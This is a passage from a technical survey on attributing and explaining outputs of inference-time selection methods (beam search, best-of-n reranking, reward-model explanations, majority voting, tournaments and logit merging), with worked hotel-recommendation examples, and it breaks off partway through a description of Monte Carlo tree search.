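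With the same reward model, beam search can keep different partial solutions depending on how it combines the scores of their steps. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) ranks partial solutions by their lowest step score when it tests process reward models, while Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used only the latest step's score in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 ranks below one with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 under the first rule and above it under the second.

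Dalal and colleagues also logged individual selections. Their simpler scorer was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, on average, under the generator's own probabilities. On one biology question, the search chose a path leading to the wrong answer, C, with a score of −3.0405, over a path to the correct answer, A, with −3.0496, a margin of 0.009. Across 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3 percent of cases. In such cases, it is accurate to explain the choice by the winner's higher score, but the score is hardly evidence that the winner was better.

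Wider beams make this problem worse, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong path to get a score that is too high. Dalal and colleagues modelled a choice between one correct candidate and many wrong ones. If the correct candidate is better by $\Delta$ and the scores contain random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, they expect search to help for up to

$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

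candidates. This gives about 2.6 candidates when $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, 8.4 when it is twice as large, and 91 when it is three times as large. The limit is cautious, since real searches often have several correct candidates to choose from.

Their experiments with 5,975 questions in ten subjects fit this picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without selection (width 1) and with a beam of width 4, which compares 16 candidates at a time:

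| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The largest beam width tested was 4, so the results do not show how wide the beam can get before it hurts performance with the process reward model.

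Process reward models also make mistakes, and Joo and Klabjan point out that one score that is too low can permanently remove a partial solution that would have led to the right answer. Their method chooses which set of partial solutions to keep based on both high scores and variety. It improved on ordinary search guided by the same reward models by 17 to 35 percent on average. A partial solution can be kept because it differs from the others, so its own score does not fully explain why it was kept.

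An off-the-shelf language model can score reasoning in place of a specially trained reward model. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026), a larger language model chooses between chunks of a smaller model's reasoning. This method matched or beat search guided by a 72-billion-parameter process reward model on most of five mathematics benchmarks. On a set of school-level problems, solutions chosen with the reward model were on average 80 percent longer than those chosen with the larger language model. The length of the reasoning a user sees can therefore depend on the scorer as well as the generator.

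*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies beam search to long chains of thought. Its system, Gambit, runs 256 attempts at a problem in parallel and scores them with a small network that takes the generator's internal activity as input. At regular intervals, it stops the 16 lowest-scoring attempts and starts new branches from the 16 highest-scoring ones that are far enough along. A vote weighted by the scores then decides the final answer. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Gambit reached 65.0 percent accuracy, compared with 61.7 percent for a method that uses the same scorer to stop attempts but never replaces them. Plain majority voting reached 50.8 percent and used two and a half times as many tokens as Gambit.

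A single choice of branch can have a large effect. On one hard problem, Yang and colleagues paused 64 attempts midway and started 64 continuations from the highest-scoring one. Of these, 87.5 percent reached the right answer, compared with 6.2 percent of independent attempts. An explanation of such an answer should therefore include the system's choice of that branch. It may also have to include the state of the hardware. Gambit halts its lowest-ranked running attempt whenever the graphics chip's memory is nearly full, so it can halt an attempt earlier on a machine with less memory.

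## Best-of-n sampling and reranking

In best-of-n sampling, a generator writes $n$ complete candidates, and a selector then picks the one with the highest score. Because the generator writes the candidates independently and the system discards none before they are complete, a short formula gives the probability that it returns any particular text.

### The probability that a text wins

Take a text $y$ with model probability $p$. Let $F$ be the chance that a single draw from the generator scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, only $y$ itself can match $y$'s score, so $F - F^- = p$. The best of $n$ candidates scores no higher than $y$ if all $n$ draws score no higher, which has probability $F^n$. It scores strictly lower with probability $(F^-)^n$. The difference is the chance that $y$ wins:

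$$P_n(y) = F^n - (F^-)^n$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) write the same probability as a product:

$$P_n(y) = p \times F^{\,n-1} \times C, \qquad C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{F^-}{F}\right)^{i-1}$$

The factor $C$ corrects for the possibility that several candidates are the same text, and it always lies between 1 and $n$. Any one long answer is so improbable that $F^-$ and $F$ are almost equal, which makes $C$ almost exactly $n$. The probability is then about $n\,p\,F^{n-1}$. There are $n$ places where $y$ could turn up, it has probability $p$ in each, and the other $n-1$ candidates must all score lower. In logarithms:

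$$\log P_n(y) \approx \log n + \log p + (n-1)\log F$$

The usual attribution target, $\log p$, covers the generator but omits the term $(n-1)\log F$, whose weight grows with each extra candidate.

Suppose that deleting one sentence from a prompt lowers $\log p$ by 1 and does not change $F$. That sentence scores 1 for any $n$. Deleting a second sentence does not change $p$ but moves the answer from the 98th percentile of the selector's ranking to the 90th. The second sentence scores $(n-1)\ln(0.98/0.90)$, which is 0.26 for 4 candidates, 1.3 for 16 and 5.4 for 64. Under the standard target, it scores 0 for any $n$. Sessa and colleagues describe the same shift as a trade-off in which, apart from the correction for repeats, best-of-n optimally balances a high average $\log F$ against closeness to the generator, with closeness weighted by $1/(n-1)$.

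The term $(n-1)\log F$ depends on both the selector and the generator, because $F$ is a percentile among the generator's own texts. An edit to the prompt can change $F$ without changing any text's score, by making the generator produce better or worse competing samples. A researcher can separate the two effects by first rescoring a fixed set of samples with the edited prompt, which isolates the selector's effect, and then drawing new samples, which adds the generator's effect.

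The formula uses scores only through $F$, so any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the output distribution unchanged (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024, *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*). Attributing the winner's reward score to the prompt therefore can't explain why that candidate won. A sentence in the prompt that adds two points to every candidate's score would get a high attribution but have no effect on which candidate wins.

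Nobody can compute $F$ exactly for long texts, so Amini and colleagues estimate it by drawing fresh samples and counting how many score lower than $y$. The losing candidates from the original run are a poor substitute because, by definition, they all scored lower than $y$. Sessa and colleagues warn that errors in the estimate matter more as $n$ grows. If 32 fresh samples all score lower than $y$, the estimate of $F$ is 1 and the selector term is 0. But a text with a true $F$ of 0.95 would produce that result about one time in five, and its selector term at $n = 64$ is −3.2.

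### The hotel example with a selector

In the hotel example, the generator recommends X with probability 0.2, and the selector ranks X above Y as long as sentence B, the request for brevity, is in the prompt. The system then returns X unless all the candidates recommend Y, so with four candidates the chance of X is $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.590$. Removing sentence A, about the station, lowers the generator's probability of recommending X to 0.1 and the chance that the system returns X to $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344$. Without B, the selector ranks Y above X, so the user receives X only if all four candidates recommend it, and the chance falls to $0.2^4 = 0.0016$.

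| Candidates | Chance of X, full prompt | Without A | Without B | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.0016 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.972 | 0.815 | Below 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.999 | Below 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

With four candidates, sentence B has more than twice the effect of sentence A, even though B scored zero on log-probability. B has no effect with one candidate, because the selector has nothing to choose between. A's effect rises at first because extra candidates give the selector more chances to find an X. It peaks at 0.27 with six candidates and then falls, because a large batch will almost certainly contain an X even without A.

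A's effect also depends on B. In a prompt without B, four candidates yield X with probability 0.0016 if A is present and 0.0001 if it is not, so A makes almost no difference. The Shapley values are 0.12 for A and 0.47 for B, out of a total of 0.59.

The rare-text approximation fails here because X is common. It would put the chance of X at $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ instead of 0.590. The approximation holds for a hotel that the generator almost never mentions, and A keeps its influence. Doubling the generator's chance of writing the recommendation then doubles the chance that the user sees it, until $n$ is large enough for the recommendation to appear in most batches.

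### How far selection can move the output

Selection can return only what the generator has written. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, contrasts this with further training, which can make a text that the generator almost never wrote come up routinely. Best-of-$n$ can multiply a text's probability by at most $n$, because in the factorisation $F$ is at most 1 and $C$ is at most $n$. If deleting a sentence cuts the generator's chance of recommending a hotel to one in a million, best-of-64 will return that recommendation at most 64 times in a million, however highly the selector ranks it. There is no such limit on how much best-of-$n$ can reduce a text's probability, so a low-ranked text can become practically impossible.

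The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the shift across all texts. It is the average of $\log(P_n(y)/p(y))$ over the texts that the system returns. Researchers had long used the expression

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

as its exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound, equal to 0.64 for 4 candidates and 3.17 for 64. The bound is close when the generator is unlikely to write the same text twice, and loose when the best text is a common one. In the hotel example the true divergence is 0.36 for 4 candidates and approaches 1.61 as $n$ grows, while the bound keeps rising.

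The selector can be important even when the divergence is small. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a log-probability of −71, and best-of-64 can raise that by at most 4.2. But if the generator was about equally likely to write each of the 64 candidates, the selector's ranking almost entirely determines which one the user sees.

The number of candidates can itself cause an output. Wahi gives an exact example with five possible outputs and a selector that overrates two rare, poor ones. The table shows the best output and the two overrated ones, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

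| Candidates | Best output (quality 0.9) | First overrated output (quality 0.4) | Second overrated output (quality 0.1) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Every row has the same prompt, generator and selector. Someone who receives the worst of these outputs from a system with 1,000 candidates would very probably have received a better one if the operator had set $n$ to 8.

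### When the formula does not apply

The formula assumes independent draws from one generator and a selector that scores each candidate on its own. If each candidate comes from a different generator, the chance that generator $i$ supplies the winning text $y$ is $p_i(y)$ times the value of $F$ for every other generator. The prompt can then affect the output through models that wrote none of the returned text. When a system reranks the final list of a beam search, the candidates are not random. A text must make the final list and then outscore the others on it, so an explanation needs both the text's margin at the search cut-off and its margin over the runner-up.

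Some selectors do not produce scores. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains small reasoning models to read all the candidates together and output the number of the best one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a model that compares two responses at a time. It shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next candidate. If the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the last of the three in the order always wins, so the shuffle determines which of them is chosen.

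The selector's criteria also don't explain the choice between tied candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four its top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. With random tie-breaking, each text in a tied group wins in proportion to its model probability, so the standard attribution target is the right one within that group.

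### Asking a reward model why it preferred an answer

A reward model's score means little except in comparison with its score for another response. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, therefore explain comparisons. Given a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, their method works as follows:

1. Ask a language model, GPT-4o, which words in the responses bear on a given attribute. There are 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, assertiveness and verbosity.
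2. Have it rewrite the preferred response to be worse on that attribute, or the rejected response to be better, while concentrating its changes around those words.
3. Score the rewritten response and compare it with the other original.

If the edit flips the reward model's preference, it is a counterfactual, and the attribute mattered to the decision. The edit is a semifactual if the preference stays the same despite the change.

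Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small open reward models, using 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. They measured how often it could reverse the model's preference both by worsening the preferred response and by improving the rejected one. It succeeded in 69 percent of comparisons about harmful requests and 80 percent of those about helpfulness, compared with 26 and 21 percent for the better of two less targeted editing methods. On the third dataset, where responses ran to about 800 words, the method succeeded in only 33 percent of comparisons, so a user with a long answer may well get no counterfactual.

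The edits can reveal different reasons behind the same choice. Two of the reward models preferred a response that declined to reveal who owned a phone number. The first model's preference reversed when edits made that response less polite or less assertive, while the second's reversed only for edits to the response's sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference had the more trustworthy basis. But that model also scored a refusal to help with betting on dog fights higher when an edit made the refusal disrespectful to the user.

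For best-of-n, the natural comparison is between the winner and the runner-up, because an edit that lowers the winner's score would have changed what the user received only if the score fell below the runner-up's.

### Side effects of editing

Rewriting a response tends to change more than the chosen attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows this with film reviews to which typos had been added. One review began with a vowel and had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference. Comparing only the original and the first rewrite would have wrongly suggested that the first letter caused the two-point increase.

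Their remedy is to compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, since both have passed through the same editor. For responses that originally have an attribute, the estimated effect is the average of

$$R(\text{rewritten without it, then with it again}) - R(\text{rewritten without it})$$

where $R$ is the reward. The side effects cancel on average if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the reward. In the vowel test, the estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, while the estimates from single rewrites and from plain averages drifted away from it.

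The correction matters for a common explanation of best-of-n outputs, that the selector favours long answers. Reber and colleagues found that length has a much smaller effect than plain averages indicate, and suggest that the apparent bias may be mostly an artefact. However, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found problems with length in five high-quality reward models, along with sycophancy, overconfidence and a bias towards the styles of particular language models. This style bias could decide the outcome when the candidates come from different generators. RATE estimates an average over many responses, so it can show that a reward model tends to favour an attribute, but not that the attribute decided a particular selection.

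### Training a model to explain the selector

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain in its own words why one response in a pair scored higher, since a fixed list of attributes limits what an explanation can contain. One such reason is "Restates the original equation before solving it." The explainer first learns from examples written by GPT-4o, then proposes several reasons for each pair. The researchers test each reason with two edits. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its reward. They then train the explainer further to favour reasons that pass both tests.

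The table shows results for FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, on 300 new pairs with three reasons each. The last column is the percentage of cases in which the stated reasons were enough to predict which response the reward model preferred.

| Source of the reasons | Adding raised the reward | Removing lowered it | Both | Preference predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes (Jiang and colleagues) | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 74.5 |
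| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 74.6 |
| Explainer before training on test results | 45.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 73.6 |
| Explainer after training on test results | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 91.6 |

Training on the reward model's actual reactions clearly helps, but more than half of the best explainer's reasons still fail at least one of the two tests. Edits that moved the reward up or down at random would pass both a quarter of the time. The explainer also trained on the kind of test used to evaluate it, although a different language model made the evaluation edits.

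A reason can pass both tests without explaining the choice, because an edit only has to move the reward in the right direction. In one example, a user asks how many legs a MacBook has. The response that says it has none scores 3.6, and the response that says it has four scores −3.1. All three reasons pass, but no single edit changes which response wins. The largest change raises the losing response's score by 5.7 points, which still leaves it one point behind.

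In another example, the reason does account for the choice. Two responses try to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$. One works through the steps to $v = 24$ and scores 4.8, while the other just gives $v = 4$ and scores 2.4. Removing the step-by-step explanation lowers the first response's score by 3.6 points, which would have made it lose. Both answers are wrong, since the solution is $v = -1$.

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for general biases in a reward model based on Mistral 7B. From 50 pairs the model had scored, they identified six biases, including padding, polished wording, restating the user's context and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. They then trained the model on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data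 raised it to 76.2 percent, so the discovered biases account for only part of the gain.

### Reward models built from experts

Some reward models have a structure that makes their scores easier to take apart. In a mixture-of-experts reward model, several small scoring components, the experts, each rate the response, and a router that reads only the prompt decides how much weight each expert gets. *Beyond Routing Weights*, by Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), proposes to measure an expert's role in a decision by its contribution contrast:

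$$\Delta c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\bigl[r_k(x, y_w) - r_k(x, y_l)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the weight of expert $k$ for prompt $x$, and the bracket is the difference between its scores for the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The experts' contrasts add up exactly to the difference in reward. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.7 and scores the responses 2.0 and 1.9, while another has a weight of 0.2 and scores them 3.0 and 1.0. The first contributes 0.07 and the second 0.40. Earlier work described experts by the prompts on which they had the most weight, an approach that would have selected the first expert here.

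Wang and colleagues take the ten pairs on which each expert has the largest contrast and ask a language model to summarise what those pairs have in common, to find out what the expert responds to. They tested this with 20 experts on two preference datasets. On the pairs with the largest contrasts, the expert and the full model ranked the same response higher 97.4 percent of the time on one dataset and 92.9 percent on the other. For an earlier model trained and interpreted through routing weights, the figures were 87.9 and 61.6 percent.

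High agreement is partly automatic, because an expert that supplies much of the difference in reward will usually favor the same output as the total reward. A stricter test removes the expert and checks whether the preference flips, which happened in only 1.3 and 7.2 percent of cases. Most of the time the other experts would have led to the same choice, so naming one expert as the reason overstates its importance. The method also needs a reward model with this architecture, and its benefits depended heavily on a training objective that encourages distinct contributions.

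Because the router's weights depend on the prompt, this structure could show how sentence B works in the hotel example. If deleting B moves weight away from an expert that favours short answers, that expert's contrast shrinks. The change in each expert's contrast is that expert's share of B's effect on the margin.

### Selectors with simple or unrelated reasons

Some selectors choose an output without judging its quality. In *The Virtues of Brevity*, Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models write five solutions to each problem and returned the one with the fewest tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 400 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

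| Model | Single attempt | Shortest | Most common answer | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 78.2 |
| Grok-3-mini | 81.0 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 85.5 |

The rule nearly matches majority voting on these problems. On a programming benchmark, where voting is impossible because no two programs have to be identical, the rule raised scores by 2.7 and 0.9 points for two of the models and lowered Grok-3-mini's by 0.3.

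The full explanation of any one selection is that the chosen solution had fewer tokens than the other four, which is easy to check and has nothing to do with the solution's content. Dinardi and colleagues argue that models keep writing when they are unsure, and in 58 to 67 percent of cases the longer of two correct solutions did contain a higher density of words such as "maybe" and "wait". This helps to explain why choosing the shortest solution works on average, but not why the system returned a particular answer, since it would choose a hesitant solution of 4,000 tokens over a confident one of 4,010.

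A rule that picks the candidate with the fewest tokens does not use the prompt, so the prompt affects the output only through the generator. Even so, the generator's log-probability can give the wrong direction for that effect. Suppose a prompt asks for brevity, and the system returns a short answer when 30 percent of the generator's texts are even shorter. Deleting the request halves the generator's chance of writing that answer, but it also makes the other texts longer, so that only 5 percent are now shorter than the answer. With five candidates, the deletion multiplies the chance of returning the answer by $0.5 \times (0.95/0.70)^4$, or about 1.7. The request therefore made the answer less likely to be returned, but leave-one-out on log-probability gives the request a positive score of 0.69.

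A selector that appears to judge reasoning may not do so either. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) studies selection based on the probabilities a model assigns to each candidate's text. The experiment blocked the model's attention between reasoning steps, so it scored each step without seeing the others. Selection accuracy rose slightly for Qwen and fell from 29.1 to 28.7 percent for Llama, but it fell by 6.9 percent for Phi. It would therefore be a mistake to explain selections by Qwen or Llama by how well the steps follow from one another.

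*Best-of-Evidence* (2026), by contrast, makes the selector's reasons explicit. It breaks the candidates into claims, records whether each candidate asserts or denies each claim, and directs a limited amount of checking to the claims that could change the choice. An operator could then report, for instance, that a lookup confirmed a figure that the winner asserted and the runner-up denied.

### What the operator has to record

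The returned text alone is not enough for any of these explanations. To explain a best-of-n output later, an operator has to keep:

- **All the candidates.** The losing texts define the comparison that the winner won. With the shortest-answer rule, Dinardi and colleagues save computation by stopping every other attempt once the first one finishes, so the rival answers never exist and the log can contain only their beginnings.
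- **Their scores, with the exact input to the selector.** The scores identify the runner-up and the margin. The selector may have read a different prompt from the generator, and a sentence that it never saw cannot have affected its ranking directly.
- **The number of candidates, with any rule for stopping early or breaking ties.** Without $n$, nobody can weigh the generator term against the selector term. Selectors that compare pairs also require a record of the order.
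- **The version of the selector.** He and colleagues changed what their reward models preferred with one round of extra training. Rescoring old candidates with an updated model would explain a choice that the system never made.

With these records, testing sentence B in the hotel example takes four calls to the selector and no new text from the generator. Testing sentence A also requires new or replayed candidates. An operator who kept only answer X and its log-probability would not know whether X was the best of 4 candidates or of 64, so they could not tell whether A changed the chance of X by 25 percentage points or by 0.1.

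## Majority votes, tournaments and tree search

A majority vote over a reasoning model's attempts counts only their final answers, so it selects an answer but not a chain of thought. If eleven of twenty chains end in the same number, the system could display any of the eleven as its reasoning, and they may reach that number in different ways.

What matters for the vote is therefore the probability of the answer $a$, added up over every chain of thought $c$ that could lead to it:

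$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, c)$$

Only sampling can estimate this sum. Attributing the log-probability of one displayed chain can give a very different result. For example, deleting a sentence from the prompt might make that exact chain a thousand times less likely, while the generator still reaches the same answer just as often through differently worded chains.

### The hotel example with a vote

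Suppose the hotel system draws an odd number $n$ of answers and returns the hotel that most of them recommend. If a single draw recommends X with probability $p$, the chance that X wins is

$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

Sentence A, about the station, raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Draws | Chance of X, full prompt | Chance of X without A | Difference | Log of the ratio |
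|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 1.91 |
| 25 | 0.0004 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 7.73 |

With five draws, voting shrinks A's effect from 0.10 to 0.049, because Y usually wins with or without A, but the log ratio grows. Five votes act much like a temperature of 0.5, and both magnify effects near an even split. For example, an edit that lowers the chance of X in a single draw from 0.55 to 0.45 lowers the chance that X wins the vote by 0.19 with five draws and by 0.69 with 101.

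Under majority voting, sentence B, the request for brevity, has no effect however many answers are drawn, because it affected the output only through the selector, and counting votes does not involve the prompt. Under best-of-four with a selector that reads the prompt, B had more than twice the effect of A, so changing only the selection rule reverses which sentence matters more.

A traveller who received X might also ask which of the five attempts were responsible. If the vote was three to two, changing any one of the three attempts for X would have changed the output. If it was four to one or unanimous, changing a single attempt would not have changed it. In this example, 88 percent of X's wins are by three to two, compared with 22 percent of Y's. Most recommendations of Y would therefore have been the same without any one of the attempts, however persuasive its reasoning.

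### When more attempts make the answer worse

Even if X is the better hotel, more attempts make the vote less likely to choose it. The chance that at least one attempt recommends X rises from 0.20 with one attempt to 0.67 with five and 0.996 with 25, but the chance that X wins the vote falls almost to zero.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the general version. As the number of attempts grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer. On any problem where that answer is wrong, the accuracy of voting falls towards 0, even as the chance that some attempt is right rises towards 1. They measured the gap with published records of repeated attempts at school-level problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500):

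| Problems and model | Attempts per problem | Single attempt correct | Vote correct | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, voting stopped improving after about 64 attempts. These averages level off but do not fall, so the harm in the paper's title applies to individual problems. The models are also old and small, and a stronger model's most common answer would be right more often.

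An answer can win the vote without a majority. The MATH-500 model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45 percent because the wrong answers were scattered.

With many attempts, majority voting in effect picks the model's most probable answer, just as greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. A suitable attribution target is therefore the gap between the probabilities of the two leading answers.

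The hotel calculation treats attempts at one prompt as independent. The MATH-500 records support this, since a problem's success rate varied across five separate sessions barely more than expected by chance. Difficulty varied far more between problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for estimating average accuracy on a benchmark, 10,000 attempts at each problem give only about as much information as two independent ones. A study that averages attribution scores over many prompts probably has a similar limit, and would gain more from adding new prompts than from rerunning the same ones.

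### Tournaments with rewriting

Voting requires answers that can match exactly, which programs and essays almost never do. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, replace the vote with a tournament in which the generator also acts as judge:

1. The model writes 20 solutions to a problem.
2. It compares each solution with four others chosen at random, picks the better of each pair or declares a tie, and writes a short case for each side.
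3. The system converts the results into one ranking.
4. The top five solutions stay in the pool unchanged. The model also rewrites the top fifteen, including those five, in response to the criticisms from step 2, and may abandon the old approach entirely. The bottom five drop out.
5. After three rounds of steps 2 to 4, the model compares each solution with ten others, and the system returns the top-ranked one.

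The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate $i$ a score $s_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

A score lead of 1 means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. The system chooses the scores that best fit all the results, with a small penalty on large scores. A candidate that won two of its four comparisons against strong opponents ranks above one that won two of four against weak opponents. A candidate's rank therefore depends partly on comparisons between other candidates and on the random draw of opponents.

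Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 192 competitive programming problems with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 73 problems from the competition site Codeforces, it raised the model's estimated rating from 2851 to 3256. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions on the 64 hardest of the 192 problems:

| Pool | Random candidate | Top-ranked candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Original 20 solutions | 11 | 23 |
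| After three rounds of rewriting | 36 | 50 |

The table lets us divide the total gain of 39 points between ranking and rewriting. Ranking adds 12 points in the original pool and 14 in the final one, while rewriting adds 25 points to a random candidate and 27 to the top-ranked one. The Shapley values are 13 points for ranking and 26 for rewriting. This split is approximate because the rewriting rounds use the rankings to drop candidates, and the final ranking uses more comparisons than the original one.

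The judge's reliability limits the method, so winning the tournament is little reason to trust an answer when the judge is unreliable. On 500 pairs of programs, the model picked the better one 86 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when it judged programs one at a time. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects, the accuracy of the top-ranked answer fell from 58.5 to 54.3 percent over two rounds, while majority voting on the same pools improved by 3.1 points. Accuracy rose in mathematics, biology and physics but fell by 25 points in the humanities and social sciences, which had only eight questions.

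### An answer without a single line of descent

A best-of-n winner is one of the generator's original texts, but a tournament winner may depend on many earlier texts. If the winner is a rewrite from the last round, the model wrote it with the parent solution and the criticisms from four comparisons in its input, and those criticisms depended on the parent's four opponents. Each of those five texts may depend on five more from the round before. That allows for 25 influences in a pool of 20, so every original attempt may have shaped the answer, including those that were eliminated.

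The criticisms have a substantial effect. In a separate test with 306 wrong programs, rewriting each program once corrected 48 of them without feedback and 74 with criticisms from four comparisons. A losing candidate can therefore improve the winner by exposing a flaw in the program from which the winner was rewritten.

Computing the probability of the final text from the user's prompt alone would describe a forward pass that the system never ran. Using the actual input to the last rewrite would be correct, but it would probably attribute much of the output to the parent solution and leave the effect of the user's own sentences unexplained. Deleting a sentence from the prompt and rerunning the whole system avoids both problems, but one run takes about 285 model calls, so 100 runs with the sentence and 100 without would take about 57,000.

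### Merging chains token by token

A different method, ThinkMerge, combines chains of thought while the model writes the answer. As Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, describe it, the model first writes $K$ separate chains. For each token of the answer, it then runs a forward pass after each chain and averages the logits:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} z^{(k)}$$

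The system picks a token from the resulting probabilities and appends it to all $K$ copies of the text. On hard problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the method raised first-attempt success by 8.28 percent for DeepCoder-14B and 7.58 percent for Qwen3-8B. It matched or slightly beat majority voting on mathematics and science questions where voting is possible.

Averaging logits has a useful property for attribution. The merged margin between two tokens, the difference between their logits, is exactly the average of the margins in the separate chains. Suppose three chains precede the choice of hotel:

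| Chain | Probability of X | Margin of X over Y | Contribution to the merged margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.28 |
| Merged | 0.54 | 0.17 | |

Y would win a vote between the chains' most probable hotels by two to one, but merging the chains makes X slightly more probable because chain 1 gives it such a high probability. The last column divides the credit exactly and requires no extra runs.

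The division applies to one token at a time. Once the system has written "X", chains 2 and 3 continue from a recommendation that neither favoured, which affects their logits for the next words. The finished answer may be one that no single chain would have produced. Timing can also affect which chains take part. In one variant, the system starts the answer as soon as a set number of chains have finished, so a longer chain may have no influence.

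### Commercial parallel modes

Google and OpenAI both sell modes that do extra work in parallel, and their public accounts suggest that an answer can draw on more than one parallel attempt. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes a mode that generates many ideas at once, "even revising or combining different ideas over time". Doshi (2025), a Google product director, wrote in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that the next version explores several hypotheses simultaneously. The mode was still available in 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists results for it from February of that year.

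OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses parallel computation. The company generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where the setting could change the risks. This may be reasonable for average behaviour, but GPT-5.5 is a weaker proxy for explaining a single Pro answer, because its probabilities leave out whatever the setting does with the parallel results.

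According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a later pro mode does more work on a request before it returns a single answer. OpenAI does not say there whether the mode votes, picks a winner or merges drafts. It does describe a separate multi-agent feature, in which one instance of the model coordinates several others in parallel and combines their results. The GPT-6 models also have a pro mode. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, developers can see how many reasoning tokens a request used but not the reasoning itself. They therefore cannot see the discarded attempts, which an explanation of the selection would need.

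### Explaining tree search

Votes and tournaments start with a fixed number of attempts, whereas Monte Carlo tree search decides where to spend the next attempt on the basis of earlier results. It is best known from programs that play board games. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree of positions examined so far, choosing the most promising move at each point.
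2. On reaching a position with an untried move, add that move to the tree.
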